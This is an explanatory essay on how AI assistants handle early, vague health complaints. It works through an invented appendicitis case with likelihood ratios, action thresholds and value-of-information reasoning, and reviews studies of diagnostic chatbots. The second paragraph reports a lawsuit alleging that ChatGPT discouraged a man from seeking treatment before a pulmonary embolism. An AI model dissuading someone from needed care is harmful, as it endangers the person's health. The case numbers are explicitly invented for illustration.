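# What AI assistants should do when the evidence cannot yet support an answer, with early medical complaints as the model case

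## An early complaint and the choices it leaves open

Many of the questions people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are about health, and some come too early for anyone to answer well. For example, a person might describe in a line or two a pain that began that morning and ask what it is. Doctors call the list of conditions that could explain such a complaint a differential diagnosis. Early on, when the signs do not yet separate the possible causes, that list can be long. The assistant still has to reply. It can list the possibilities, ask for more information, advise waiting, settle on one answer or action, or send the person to a clinician.

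In the United States such questions are now common. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. Of these, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, 25% to work out what was causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in May that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Most people seem to use the assistant alongside a doctor, but in a late 2025 Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, reports a lawsuit by a Florida man who alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a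 blood clot in his lung (a pulmonary embolism) nearly killed him.

### Why the first contact often comes too early

Diseases take time to become recognisable. Zwaan and Singh (2015), in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, describe the usual sequence: a disease starts, the patient later notices symptoms, and later still the symptoms become distinct enough for a doctor to diagnose it. They imagine a patient with a cough and a temperature of 37.9°C, whose doctor diagnoses influenza. Two days later the temperature is 38.9°C and a second doctor finds pneumonia on an X-ray. The first doctor may have missed the pneumonia, or there may have been none to find on day one. Even with hindsight, it is hard to tell which.

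Appendicitis, an inflammation of the small pouch at the start of the large intestine, follows this pattern closely. According to Salö, Tiselius and colleagues (2025), in *Swedish national guidelines for diagnosis and management of acute appendicitis*, it usually begins with malaise and a moderate pain that is central or hard to place, often with nausea. The pain then moves to the lower right of the abdomen, usually within a few hours. Brown-Forestiere, Furiato and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Appendicitis*, studied 18 patients whom a New Jersey emergency department had sent home and who returned within 72 hours with appendicitis. Doctors had noted lower-right pain in 4 of them at the first visit and in 15 at the second, on average about 24 hours later. Because the sample includes only missed cases, it gives no rate for appendicitis in general, but it shows how much clearer the symptoms can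 become within a day.

Different diseases can also begin with similar symptoms. Salö and colleagues treat appendicitis as a possibility in "virtually all cases of acute abdominal pain", and they list common alternatives including constipation, kidney stones and pneumonia at the base of the lung. In children, diarrhoea may be the first sign of appendicitis, and *Making a Decision between Acute Appendicitis and Acute Gastroenteritis* names suspected gastroenteritis (a gut infection) as the main reason for late diagnosis. Slower diseases present the same problem. In *Healthcare professionals' perspectives on diagnostic delay in rare cancers*, an interview study, a clinician gave a stuffy nose, which everyone gets from time to time, as an example of an early symptom.

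Patients also leave out relevant facts. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) points out that people without clinical training may not know which facts would help to identify a cause. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, reports that first messages generally lack necessary details for this reason. Some omissions are deliberate. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 4,510 US adults, most of whom had at some point withheld relevant information from a clinician, commonly because they did not want to be judged. People may or may not be franker with a chatbot.

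### What kind of evidence is missing

It helps to ask why a fact is missing, because the remedy depends on it.

Some missing facts are available now. The patient may know whether it hurts to cough but not have mentioned it. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested how much it helps to ask for such facts. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom-checking assistant. One version let the user lead the conversation, while the other four pressed for more information before giving a final list of diagnoses. Those four were on average 27.57% more accurate. Other facts are also available now, but they require a physical examination or a blood test, which a text conversation can't provide. Salö and colleagues rate the signs that a doctor finds by pressing and tapping on the abdomen as the most reliable clinical findings in suspected appendicitis,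 and they want blood tests in every suspected case.

Some facts do not exist yet. No question at hour eight will reveal where the pain will be at hour twelve.

Sometimes the gap is in medical knowledge. An assistant may lack something that any textbook contains, and a better assistant or a doctor can then supply it. But medicine as a whole has gaps too. Salö and colleagues write that many cases of uncomplicated appendicitis heal without surgery and that doctors have no reliable way to predict which ones will. Even knowing every fact about the patient would not settle that question.

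Waiting does not always lead to a diagnosis. *Studies of the symptom abdominal pain* (2014), a review of 14 studies in primary care, found that doctors could not specify a cause in about a third of patients. Price, Gibson and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnoses after newly recorded abdominal pain in primary care*, followed the records of 125,793 English patients aged 40 or over for a year. More than 70% of them received none of the 44 diagnoses on the researchers' list. That figure probably somewhat overstates how many went undiagnosed, since doctors may have typed a diagnosis as free text, which the researchers did not search, or diagnosed a condition outside the list. Even so, much abdominal pain apparently goes away without anyone learning its cause.

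### An invented patient

The following case and its numbers are invented. A 24-year-old man has had a vague pain around the navel for eight hours. He feels sick and has no fever. He describes this to an assistant and asks what is wrong.

| Cause | Probability | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-limiting pain (it ends without treatment) | 0.85 | a mild gut infection, or pain that nobody ever explains |
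| Appendicitis | 0.04 | |
| Other urgent causes | 0.02 | a twisted testicle, a blocked intestine |
| Causes that can wait | 0.09 | constipation, irritable bowel syndrome |

The figure of 0.04 for appendicitis is in a realistic range. *Studies of the symptom abdominal pain* reports appendicitis in 1.9% of patients who see a GP about abdominal pain, while Salö and colleagues give 2.5% to 28% for adults with acute abdominal pain, depending on whether they are seen at a health centre or an emergency department. Appendicitis is also most common between the ages of about 10 and 25. The 0.04 already accounts for everything the man has said, including his lack of fever, which is weak evidence this early because fever usually starts after the pain has moved.

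Later calculations cover only appendicitis. This is a simplification, since a doctor examining him would also look for the other urgent causes.

### How a new fact changes the probability

Suppose the man now adds that the pain has moved to the lower right. How much should that change? The standard tool is the likelihood ratio: how many times more common a finding is in people with a condition than in people without it. It works on odds, the probability that he has the condition divided by the probability that he does not:

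new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

His odds of appendicitis start at 0.04 / 0.96, or 1 to 24. RCEMLearning's *Likelihood Ratios*, a teaching page for emergency doctors, gives a likelihood ratio of 2.06 for pain that has moved. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 2.06 to 24, which is a probability of 2.06 / 26.06, or 0.079. So the best-known symptom of appendicitis roughly doubles the probability, from 4% to about 8%.

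The answer is sensitive to the ratio. Using 3.2 instead of 2.06 gives 0.118. Estimates of the ratio vary, partly because researchers study different groups of patients and partly because, as Salö and colleagues note, examiners differ a good deal in how they interpret the same history.

Likelihood ratios for several findings can be multiplied only if the findings are independent, both among people with the disease and among people without it, and often they are not. RCEMLearning lists 3.47 for a raised white cell count and 2.39 for raised C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood. Their product is about 8.3, but the listed ratio for the two together is 23.32, with a confidence interval from 6.87 to 84.79. For the invented patient, both results together would give a probability of about 0.49, with a range of 0.22 to 0.78 across that interval. A blood sample could therefore change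 the probability far more than the best question, but the estimate would still be imprecise.

### When the probability is high enough to act

A probability does not settle what to do. For that one also needs the costs of being wrong, and these are rarely equal.

Take the choice between sending the man for an examination today and not sending him. Let p be the probability of appendicitis. If he does not have it, the examination does harm C: a lost day, a bill, perhaps a scan he did not need. If he does have it, the examination brings benefit B, mostly the complications that earlier treatment avoids. On average, then, sending him gains pB and loses (1 − p)C. Sending him is the better choice when

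pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which acting does more good than not acting. Only the ratio of C to B matters, so the units can be anything. With C = 1 and B = 9, the threshold is 0.10.

At a probability of 0.04, the man is below the threshold for sending him in, because the expected gain is 0.36 and the expected loss is 0.96. If the pain has moved and the likelihood ratio for that is 2.06, his probability rises to 0.079, which is still too low. If the ratio is 3.2, he is above the threshold. The break-even ratio is 24/9, or about 2.67, so two sensible doctors could disagree about whether to send him in only because they disagree about one number in a table.

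The choice could also depend on B. Someone who thinks a needed examination does 24 times as much good as a needless one does harm has a threshold of exactly 0.04, which is the man's probability of needing an examination before he says anything more. The evidence on B is mixed. A perforated appendix is dangerous, but Salö and colleagues think most perforations happen before the patient reaches hospital, and they report no rise in perforations when surgery takes place up to 24 hours after arrival. That could mean an early examination matters a lot for a few patients and hardly at all for the rest. B = 9 is an invented average over both groups.

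Clinicians reason this way without the algebra. Zwaan and Singh observe that doctors often test for a severe disease even when it is improbable, and may not test for a probable one if delay does no harm. They also describe a 48-year-old woman who came to an emergency room with abdominal pain. Her doctor considered a blocked intestine but, after discussing it with her, chose to try a constipation remedy first to avoid a CT scan, and asked her to return if it failed. It did, and a scan the next day showed the blockage. The experts who discussed the case held that whether this was an error depended on how likely the blockage had looked on the first day and how urgently it needed treatment, not on the outcome alone.

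### Five responses, and mixtures of them

The threshold compares two options at one moment. An assistant has more than two, and can usually return to the question later. Its possible responses are these:

- Listing: it gives a differential diagnosis, usually ranked by likelihood, and leaves the choice among the conditions open.
- Asking: it requests facts that the patient could supply now.
- Waiting: it advises watchful waiting, which means deliberately putting off tests or treatment while watching how the symptoms develop, ideally with safety-netting (telling the patient which changes matter and what to do about them).
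- Committing: it settles on one cause or one course of action, at the risk of premature closure if the information is too thin to support it.
- Handing over: it declines to choose an answer, which is abstention, and passes the decision to a clinician, which is deferral.

Any response that does not settle on one answer counts as non-commitment. The term can mislead, because a reply such as "Get examined today; it may be nothing" is firm about what to do but leaves the cause open. *The necessary shift from diagnostic to prognostic research* goes further and argues that a specific diagnosis is not always an important part of managing a patient. On that view, it may be enough to identify the people at higher risk of a bad outcome and to wait and see with most of the others.

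Doctors often combine these responses. The woman with the blocked intestine got a tentative diagnosis, a treatment, a period of waiting and an instruction to return, all in one visit. *How is diagnostic uncertainty communicated and managed in real world primary care*, a study of recorded GP consultations in Britain, includes a patient with a red shin after a fall. The GP said the redness could be inflammation or infection, pointed out where it was, and explained that if it spread, the diagnosis would be cellulitis, a skin infection. A physician Tanatarova interviewed similarly recommends that people ask AI for a range of possible causes and the warning signs that mean they should see someone.

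A reply to the invented patient could do most of this in a few lines. It could say that a passing stomach upset is the most likely cause and appendicitis a less likely one, ask whether the pain has moved or hurts when he coughs, and tell him to get examined today if it settles in the lower right of his abdomen. The disagreements are therefore mostly about which part should come first and how much lost time, worry and missed disease each part could lead to.

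### Why medicine serves as a model

People also ask assistants about other problems before there is enough evidence for an answer, such as a server that has dropped its connection twice since breakfast or an odd letter from a landlord. These cases resemble the man's stomach pain in three ways that affect how the assistant should respond. Waiting will bring more evidence. The two possible mistakes differ in seriousness, since an hour of needless checking does much less harm than a corrupted database. And an engineer or a lawyer can examine the server or the letter directly, which the assistant often cannot.

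The numbers are harder to apply outside medicine. Doctors have measured how often abdominal pain turns out to be appendicitis and how far each finding shifts the odds. Few other fields have comparable data, so an assistant advising on the landlord's letter would have to guess both the probability and the threshold.

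## The case for a ranked list of possible diagnoses

At hour eight, the most accurate answer for the man with stomach pain is a list of possible causes. Several fit what he has said, some much better than others, and nothing he has said rules out the dangerous ones. An assistant that names only the most likely cause will be right about 85% of the time, but the other 15% includes every man with appendicitis, and the assistant will not have mentioned it to any of them.

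A list also stays useful after the conversation ends. If the man knows that appendicitis is possible and that the pain would then probably move to the lower right, he can recognise the change at hour fourteen without asking anyone. If he sees a doctor, he has some idea which details matter, and the doctor can start by checking the listed possibilities.

### A list for the invented patient

For this man the list could read as follows:

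1. Pain that goes away without treatment, for example from a mild gut infection: about 85 in 100 people with these symptoms.
2. Something that can wait for an ordinary appointment, such as constipation: about 9 in 100.
3. Appendicitis: about 4 in 100. It becomes more likely if the pain moves to the lower right.
4. Another urgent problem, such as a twisted testicle or a blocked intestine: about 2 in 100. Pain in a testicle or repeated vomiting would point this way.

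The top line also covers pain that remains unexplained. A list of only disease names would leave out this possibility, making each disease look more likely than it is.

### Ranking by likelihood and ranking by danger

The list above runs from most to least likely. Ranking by danger gives a very different order. One way to measure danger is to multiply the probability of each cause by the benefit of an examination today if the man has it. For appendicitis, that benefit was 9 times the harm of a needless examination. Suppose the benefit is the same for the other urgent causes and zero for the rest.

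| Cause | Probability | Benefit of examination today | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appendicitis | 0.04 | 9 | 0.36 |
| Other urgent causes | 0.02 | 9 | 0.18 |
| Causes that can wait | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-limiting pain | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Appendicitis moves from third to first, and the most likely explanation drops to the bottom. Ranking by severity alone would work poorly, because a burst aorta would then top the list for every stomach pain, even in a 24-year-old, in whom it is extremely rare.

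Ordering the list by likelihood answers the question the man asked, while ordering it by danger is closer to what a doctor needs when deciding what to check first. Either order misleads him if he reads only the top line, because he goes to bed reassured by the likelihood order or concludes from the danger order that he probably has appendicitis. Keeping the likelihood order and attaching a warning sign to each dangerous item, as in the list above, seems a reasonable compromise. *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the wording of patients' messages affects models' answers, also uses separate measures for whether a model's list includes the "highly likely" conditions and whether it includes the "safety-critical" ones.

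Ranks also depend on how finely the list divides the causes. If it split self-limiting pain into 25 equally likely items, each would have a probability of 0.034, and appendicitis at 0.04 would rank above all of them, even though nothing about the man had changed.

### What probabilities add

If the list has no numbers, the man can see that a passing upset is more likely than appendicitis, but not that it is about 21 times as likely. He also can't compare his risk with the action threshold of 0.10, or see that the two urgent diagnoses have a combined probability of 6 in 100.

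New evidence can change the probabilities without changing the order. Suppose the pain has moved, which raises the probability of appendicitis to 0.079 on the lower estimate used earlier. If this finding is equally common in all the other causes, their probabilities fall in proportion, and the causes that can wait drop from 0.09 to 0.086. Appendicitis stays third, so a list without numbers would look the same even though the probability of appendicitis has nearly doubled. Appendicitis moves up to second only on the higher estimate, 0.118.

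All of this assumes the numbers are roughly right. A wrong number could do more harm than no number because it looks precise.

### Lists in a real clinic

The best evidence for lists comes from a clinic in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, on adults who had booked an urgent care appointment. Up to five days before the visit, each patient described the complaint to AMIE while a physician watched the chat, ready to stop it. AMIE asked questions, then gave the patient a list of possible diagnoses to discuss. The doctor who would see the patient received a summary and the transcript, which included the list. Eight weeks after the visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's lists reviewed the medical records and settled on a final diagnosis.

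That diagnosis, or something very close to it, came first on AMIE's list in 55 of 98 cases (56%), in the top three in 73 (75%), and in the top seven in 88 (90%). A single answer would therefore have missed the diagnosis in 43 cases, while a list of seven missed it in 10.

The preprint counts the 100 patients who completed a chat, but its percentages are out of 98 because two of them never had the appointment. One was outside Massachusetts, so the law did not allow her video visit, and the other's symptoms had gone. Schaekermann (2026) announced the journal version on 8 October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, and press reports of it give 98 patients and the same 75% for the top three. The number of chats in which the supervising physician clarified or corrected something does seem to have changed, from three in the preprint to up to six in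 Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). In both versions, no physician had to stop a chat on safety grounds.

The 90% should be read with caution. Every patient in the study used AMIE, so it cannot show that the list led to better care than no list. The final diagnosis was also not fully independent of the list. In 52 of the 98 cases it rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and many of the doctors had read AMIE's suggestions before deciding. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in the cases without a confirming test, though not significantly so. The list could have influenced the doctors, or those cases could have been easier and needed fewer tests.

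Clinic staff had also screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study hardly tested one of the main arguments for a list, which is that it keeps dangerous possibilities under consideration.

Physicians who did not know which plans came from AMIE also compared its diagnoses and management plans with those of the patients' own doctors. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the doctors' plans were better on practicality and cost. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE, which could not examine the patient or read the medical record, was right to consider more possibilities, and that its plans were less economical as a result. AMIE's lists were usually longer, so before the comparison the researchers cut the longer list in each case to the length of the shorter one, which means the raters did not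 judge the long lists that patients saw.

### Does a list prepare anyone?

In 33 of the 44 cases where doctors read AMIE's transcript before the visit and filled in a survey, they said the transcript helped them prepare. In 57% of cases they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews with Brodeur and colleagues, doctors said they spent less of the visit gathering information and more of it checking what they had, and that patients arrived with a clearer story. These are opinions from a minority of the visits, because many doctors did not return the survey or had not had time to read the transcript.

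A randomised trial in China provides similar evidence. According to the review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, researchers assigned 2,138 people to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot called PreA. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after an unassisted chat with PreA and 4.41 minutes without one, and patients who had used it found communication easier. Patients did not save time overall, because the chat took about 3.5 minutes. PreA's reports contained a medical history and suggested tests as well as suggested diagnoses, while the control reports gave only age and sex, so much of the benefit could have come from the history. Of the 72 physicians who found PreA useful, 56 named history collection among its most valuable features.

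An older experiment better isolates the effect of the list. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (Nature, 2025), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues gave 20 clinicians 302 difficult case reports and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses for each. Clinicians using an early version of AMIE included the right diagnosis 51.7% of the time, against 44.4% for those using search engines and other standard resources. AMIE alone included it 59.1% of the time, more often than the clinicians who used it. The case reports were detailed write-ups of medical puzzles, so they were very different from the case of a man with eight hours of vague pain.

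### A test that models mostly failed

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, published in April. They tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case revealed its facts in stages and asked about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis, the treatment and some other points. Failure rates often exceeded 80% on the differential diagnosis and were lowest on the final diagnosis.

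The questions asked the model to select everything that applied, and an answer counted as a failure if it missed any correct option or included any incorrect one. Under this rule, even fairly good judgement produces a high failure rate. For example, if a model judges each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, its probability of getting the whole selection right is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so it fails 83% of the time.

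Doctors might not do much better, although Rao and colleagues did not test any. Li and colleagues asked two clinicians to review lists of plausible diagnoses for 50 patient messages. At least one clinician thought something was missing from the list in 66% of cases, but both thought so in only 18%, so they disagreed in 48%. Two people who disagree that often about what belongs on a list will seldom write identical lists.

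The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off to test the base models. That probably lowered the scores, since models that developers had optimised for reasoning averaged 0.76 on the study's overall score, against 0.67 for the rest. All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier.

That overall score, called PrIME-LLM, rewards models for doing evenly well. It plots accuracy on the five kinds of question as the corners of a pentagon and divides the pentagon's area by the largest area possible. With accuracies a₁ to a₅ in order around the pentagon, this works out as

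score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

If a model has the same accuracy a on all five, its score is a². Rao and colleagues point out that the score separates models more widely than accuracy does, ranging from 0.64 to 0.78 compared with 0.81 to 0.90 for accuracy. Squaring probably explains much of the wider spread, since 0.81² is 0.66 and 0.90² is 0.81. The two measures rank the models almost identically.

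A model that failed 80% of the time on differential diagnosis would score at most 0.68 under this formula, even if it were perfect on everything else. The best model scored 0.78, so the accuracies behind the score must include some credit for partly correct selections, at least for that model. Differential diagnosis is still the weakest area on this more lenient measure, about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis after the researchers adjust for other factors.

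The study still shows that the same models, on the same cases, were worse at choosing the full set of possibilities than at naming the diagnosis once the facts were available. A patient shouldn't assume that a model's list is complete, or that everything on it belongs there. This doesn't contradict the Boston result, because a list there counted as a success if it contained the diagnosis doctors eventually reached, whatever else was on it.

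Under Rao and colleagues' rule, a model fails if it selects one option too many or one too few. The failure rate therefore doesn't establish their claim that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", because selecting too many options isn't premature closure.

### How long models' lists are

When patients write in their own words, models tend to list too many possible diagnoses, at least by doctors' standards. Li and colleagues gave five models 2,697 messages that patients had sent to an online consultation site and compared the answers with those of the site's doctors. To judge the lists, they had three stronger models draw up sets of plausible, highly likely and dangerous conditions for each message, and kept the conditions that at least two agreed on. They then had another model rewrite the messages as neutral clinical summaries and repeated the test.

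| Measure | Models, original messages | Models, rewritten messages | Doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of diagnoses | 4.5 to 7.5 | 3.4 to 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Listed diagnoses that were plausible | 78% to 84% | 83% to 88% | 83% |
| Highly likely conditions included | 64% to 74% | 47% to 55% | 41% |
| Dangerous conditions included | 27% to 44% | 25% to 29% | 17% |
| Answers that admit to missing information | 59% to 95% | 14% to 23% | 45% |

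The models' lists were two to three times as long as the doctors' and included more of the dangerous conditions, but still left out most of those conditions. The comparison may favor the models, because models closely related to three of the five produced the sets. It may also be unfair to the doctors, who could have thought of a condition and decided not to mention it.

Each rewritten message ended by asking for the most likely diagnosis, and the instructions for rewriting forbade asking for a list, so it is unsurprising that the answers became shorter. The result may reflect how much a model's list depends on whether the user seems to want one, more than it reflects the effect of neutral language.

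### Alarm, needless tests and poor priorities

A list of possible diagnoses can frighten people. In the Boston study, a doctor rated one chat "somewhat harmful", and Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that AMIE had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious. This was one of the 44 cases in which doctors had read the transcript and answered the survey. A physician was also available after every chat to put things in context, which people using an assistant at home don't have. But doctors in the study thought AMIE's patients were less anxious than those who had searched the web, because the information fitted their own case.

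The usual reply is that the man with appendicitis is better off frightened than ignorant. This is persuasive for appendicitis, because knowing the warning sign could get him to hospital sooner. It is much weaker for a remote possibility that would not change what he does today or what he watches for, so an assistant could leave such possibilities off the list.

Needless tests are a more serious worry. Suppose 100 men with the complaint in the running case all go for an examination because they saw the word "appendicitis". The six with appendicitis or another urgent problem gain 9 each, or 54 in total, and the other 94 lose 1 each, for a net loss of 40. A defender of lists can answer that naming a condition is not the same as recommending a test for it, and that the list should state what would justify one, but people may not read it that way. AMIE's weaker marks for practicality and cost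 suggest that a system that writes a broad list may also plan more tests than a doctor would.

The last objection is that a long list can hide a failure to prioritise. A model can avoid missing anything by mentioning everything. When Li and colleagues told one model to include dangerous conditions, it included more of them, but its average list grew from 3.76 items to 8.42, which they considered much less useful. They read the doctors' short lists as a sign that doctors were prioritising rather than overlooking conditions.

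A longer list is more likely to include the final diagnosis, though. In Boston, the fourth to seventh places on AMIE's lists held the final diagnosis for 15 of the 98 patients. If every list had seven items, that is about 26 extra entries for each diagnosis gained. A doctor can skim four more lines in seconds, so the extra length seems acceptable in a list for clinicians, although physicians who supervised the chats warned that a list could anchor a doctor on the wrong diagnosis. For a worried patient at home, a shorter list with the dangerous items marked is probably better.

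### Saying what is missing

A list can look complete even when it is based on two sentences from the patient. The best defence is to state what information is missing, but models do this inconsistently. In *Green Shielding*, 59% to 95% of answers to the original messages, depending on the model, mentioned that information was missing, and all five models did this more often than the doctors. With the rewritten messages, the range fell to between 14% and 23%. The rewriting was meant to keep every medical fact and add none, so the models had no more information than before.

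For the invented patient, one more line would be enough: "You haven't said whether the pain has moved or whether it hurts to cough, and either could change this list." Li and colleagues doubt that a differential diagnosis was very useful for many of the messages they studied. Those patients had told the models too little, and a question would often have helped them more.

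## The case for asking questions first

The man with stomach pain has not said whether the pain has moved. He could answer in a few seconds, and the answer could change what he should do today. If the assistant gives advice before asking, it may have to correct that advice one message later. The case for asking first is that a short delay leads to better advice, and for this man we can roughly estimate how much better.

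### What one question is worth

The value of information is how much learning one more fact is expected to improve a decision. The decision here is whether to send the man for an examination today. As before, a needless examination does 1 unit of harm, and a man with appendicitis who stays at home misses a benefit of 9 units.

Suppose that 64% of people with appendicitis would say the pain has moved to the lower right (the question's sensitivity), and that 80% of people without it would say it hasn't (its specificity). Both figures are illustrative. Among 10,000 men with his symptoms, the answers would be:

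| Has the pain moved? | Men with appendicitis | Men without it | Probability of appendicitis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 256 | 1,920 | 0.12 |
| No | 144 | 7,680 | 0.02 |

Without the question, the best advice is for all 10,000 men to stay at home, because their 0.04 probability of appendicitis is below the threshold of 0.10. The 400 with appendicitis then lose 9 units each, for a total of 3,600, or 0.36 per man. If the assistant asks first, it can send only the men who say yes for an examination. That causes 1,920 needless examinations and leaves 144 men with appendicitis at home, for a total loss of 1,920 + 1,296 = 3,216, or 0.32 per man.

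So the question is worth about 0.04 units, or 4% of the harm of a needless examination. If a needless examination is as bad for the man as losing five hours, the question is worth asking as long as it takes him less than about 11 minutes.

Under the rule in *Value of Information* (2026), an assistant estimates this expected improvement for each possible question, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks the question with the highest result. If no question's expected improvement exceeds its penalty, the assistant acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that makes much the same comparison between asking and acting immediately. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models the choice through expected regret, which is how much worse an action is likely to turn out than the best action given full knowledge. For the man, the expected regret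 of staying at home is 0.36, and this question reduces it by about a tenth.

### When the answer would change nothing

If every possible answer leads to the same advice, the question has no value for the decision. That could easily be true here, because with the likelihood ratio of 2.06 used earlier, a yes raises the probability of appendicitis only to 0.079, and the advice is to stay at home whatever the man answers.

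The timing of the question also matters, because a man who says at hour eight that his pain hasn't moved may still notice it move later. If fewer than about 53% of men with appendicitis have noticed the pain move by hour eight, he will again be below the threshold even if he says that his has moved.

The question's value also depends on how one weighs missing a needed examination against having a needless one. The answer can change the advice for anyone who thinks a needed examination does between 7.5 and 53 times as much good as a needless one does harm. Whatever the man answers, he stays at home below that range and goes in above it. The question is most useful when the decision is close. At a ratio of 24, staying at home and going in are equally good before he answers, and the question is worth 0.42 units, eleven times the earlier figure.

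Valuing questions one at a time can underrate them, though, because a question with little value of its own may make a later question worth asking, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out. In the man's case, two questions could together change the advice even though neither would alone. If a yes to the first brings his probability to 0.079, any second, independent finding with a likelihood ratio above about 1.3 takes him over the threshold.

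### Reducing uncertainty for its own sake

Some systems choose questions by expected information gain instead, which is the average amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all possible causes, and the result is in bits. Entropy is zero when one cause is certain and highest when all causes are equally likely.

By this measure, asking whether the pain has moved gains only 0.025 bits. Now suppose that half of the self-limiting cases are gut infections and half are pains that are never explained, and that asking whether anyone else at home is ill would separate these two perfectly but reveal nothing about the other causes. That question would gain 0.85 bits, 34 times as much. But the probability of appendicitis would still be 0.04, and the man would get the same advice whatever he answered. A system that maximises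 information gain would still choose this question over the one about his pain, which has the higher value of information.

A useful answer can increase uncertainty. The man would go to a doctor only if he says the pain has moved. That answer raises his probability of appendicitis from 4% to 12%, and because 12% is further from certainty, the entropy of whether he has it rises from 0.24 to 0.52 bits.

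Information gain does have the practical advantage that nobody has to put numbers on harms and benefits, like the invented 9 used here. Patients may also want to know what is wrong even if it won't change what they do.

### How MedClarify chooses its questions

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system built around information gain. At each turn, a language model lists five candidate diagnoses with confidence scores. It then writes four questions, each meant to count against the leading diagnosis and in favour of one of the others, and a fifth to look for diseases not on the list. For each question, the model predicts how its list would change after a yes and after a no.

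The system scores each question on information gain (weighted 0.5), the medical difference between the two predicted lists (0.35), and the breadth of the lists (0.15). It asks the question with the highest score and updates its confidence by Bayes' rule. It stops after ten questions, or earlier if confidence in the leading diagnosis passes 0.97 or is more than 0.85 above confidence in the second.

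The researchers tested MedClarify on 469 published cases, with another language model playing the patient. In the hardest test, they hid everything except the patient's demographic details and main symptom. MedClarify's first diagnosis was right 26.9 percentage points more often than that of a model that answered at once, and 5.7 points more often than that of a model that asked questions without MedClarify's method of choosing them. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking questions rather than from how they were chosen. MedClarify also asked slightly fewer questions than the other questioning model, 8.96 on average against 9.81.

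These gains are probably larger than real patients would see. The simulated patient could report laboratory and imaging results from the full case record, and a patient at home does not have these. When the researchers hid one type of information at a time, accuracy fell by 19.8 points without laboratory results and by 7.2 points without symptoms. Wong and colleagues also note that they did not assess whether the questions were safe or appropriate, and that their simulated patients gave clear answers.

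Two features of the method could cause trouble in a case like the running example. First, it treats yes and no as equally likely, but the man has only a 22% chance of saying yes to the question about moved pain. With equal weights, that question seems to increase uncertainty by 0.085 bits, so it would score poorly on the largest part of the score. (With the correct weights, expected information gain is never negative.) Second, the stopping rule could end the questions too early. If an early answer ruled out the causes that can wait, self-limiting pain would rise to 0.93 and lead appendicitis by 0.89, and the system would stop without having asked anything about appendicitis.

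### A trial with real patients

The best evidence that questions help real people comes from the randomised SymptomAI trial by Breda and colleagues, mentioned earlier. Its five agents all ran on the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with different instructions:

| Agent | What it asked | When it listed diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User-led | Whatever came up in an ordinary chat | At no set point |
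| Fixed questions | Standard history-taking questions, such as where the symptom is, when it began and what makes it worse | At the end |
| Flexible questions | The same topics in its own words, skipping irrelevant ones | At the end |
| Dynamic, live list | Questions of its own choice | At every turn |
| Dynamic, final list | Questions of its own choice | At the end |

The four interviewing agents asked at most two questions per turn. The researchers counted an agent as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the one the participant later reported receiving from a clinician. The two agents that used standard questions were accurate in 77.5% of cases, and the two that chose their own were accurate in 72.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so a capable model may not need standard questions.

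Each of the four did significantly better than the user-led agent. Their average advantage was 27.57%, but the paper does not make clear whether this is a relative difference or one in percentage points. The user-led agent's accuracy would have been roughly 59% if the difference is relative and 47% if it is in percentage points. Its instructions also did not require a final list of five, so the format of its answers, rather than a lack of questions, could explain part of the gap.

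The study also compared SymptomAI with doctors. For each of 517 conversations, two clinicians read the transcript without the AI's diagnoses, and each listed five possible diagnoses. A third clinician, not knowing who wrote which list, checked their lists and SymptomAI's against the reported diagnosis. SymptomAI was more accurate (odds ratio 2.56). When SymptomAI's list was compared with a clinician's and only one contained the diagnosis, it was SymptomAI's about 2.56 times as often. The difference was largest where the clinicians were unsure of their lists, and the two did about equally well where the clinicians were confident.

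This suggests that a model can make good use of a limited history. It doesn't show that SymptomAI is better than a doctor at seeing patients, because there were only three clinicians and they could not ask their own questions or examine anyone.

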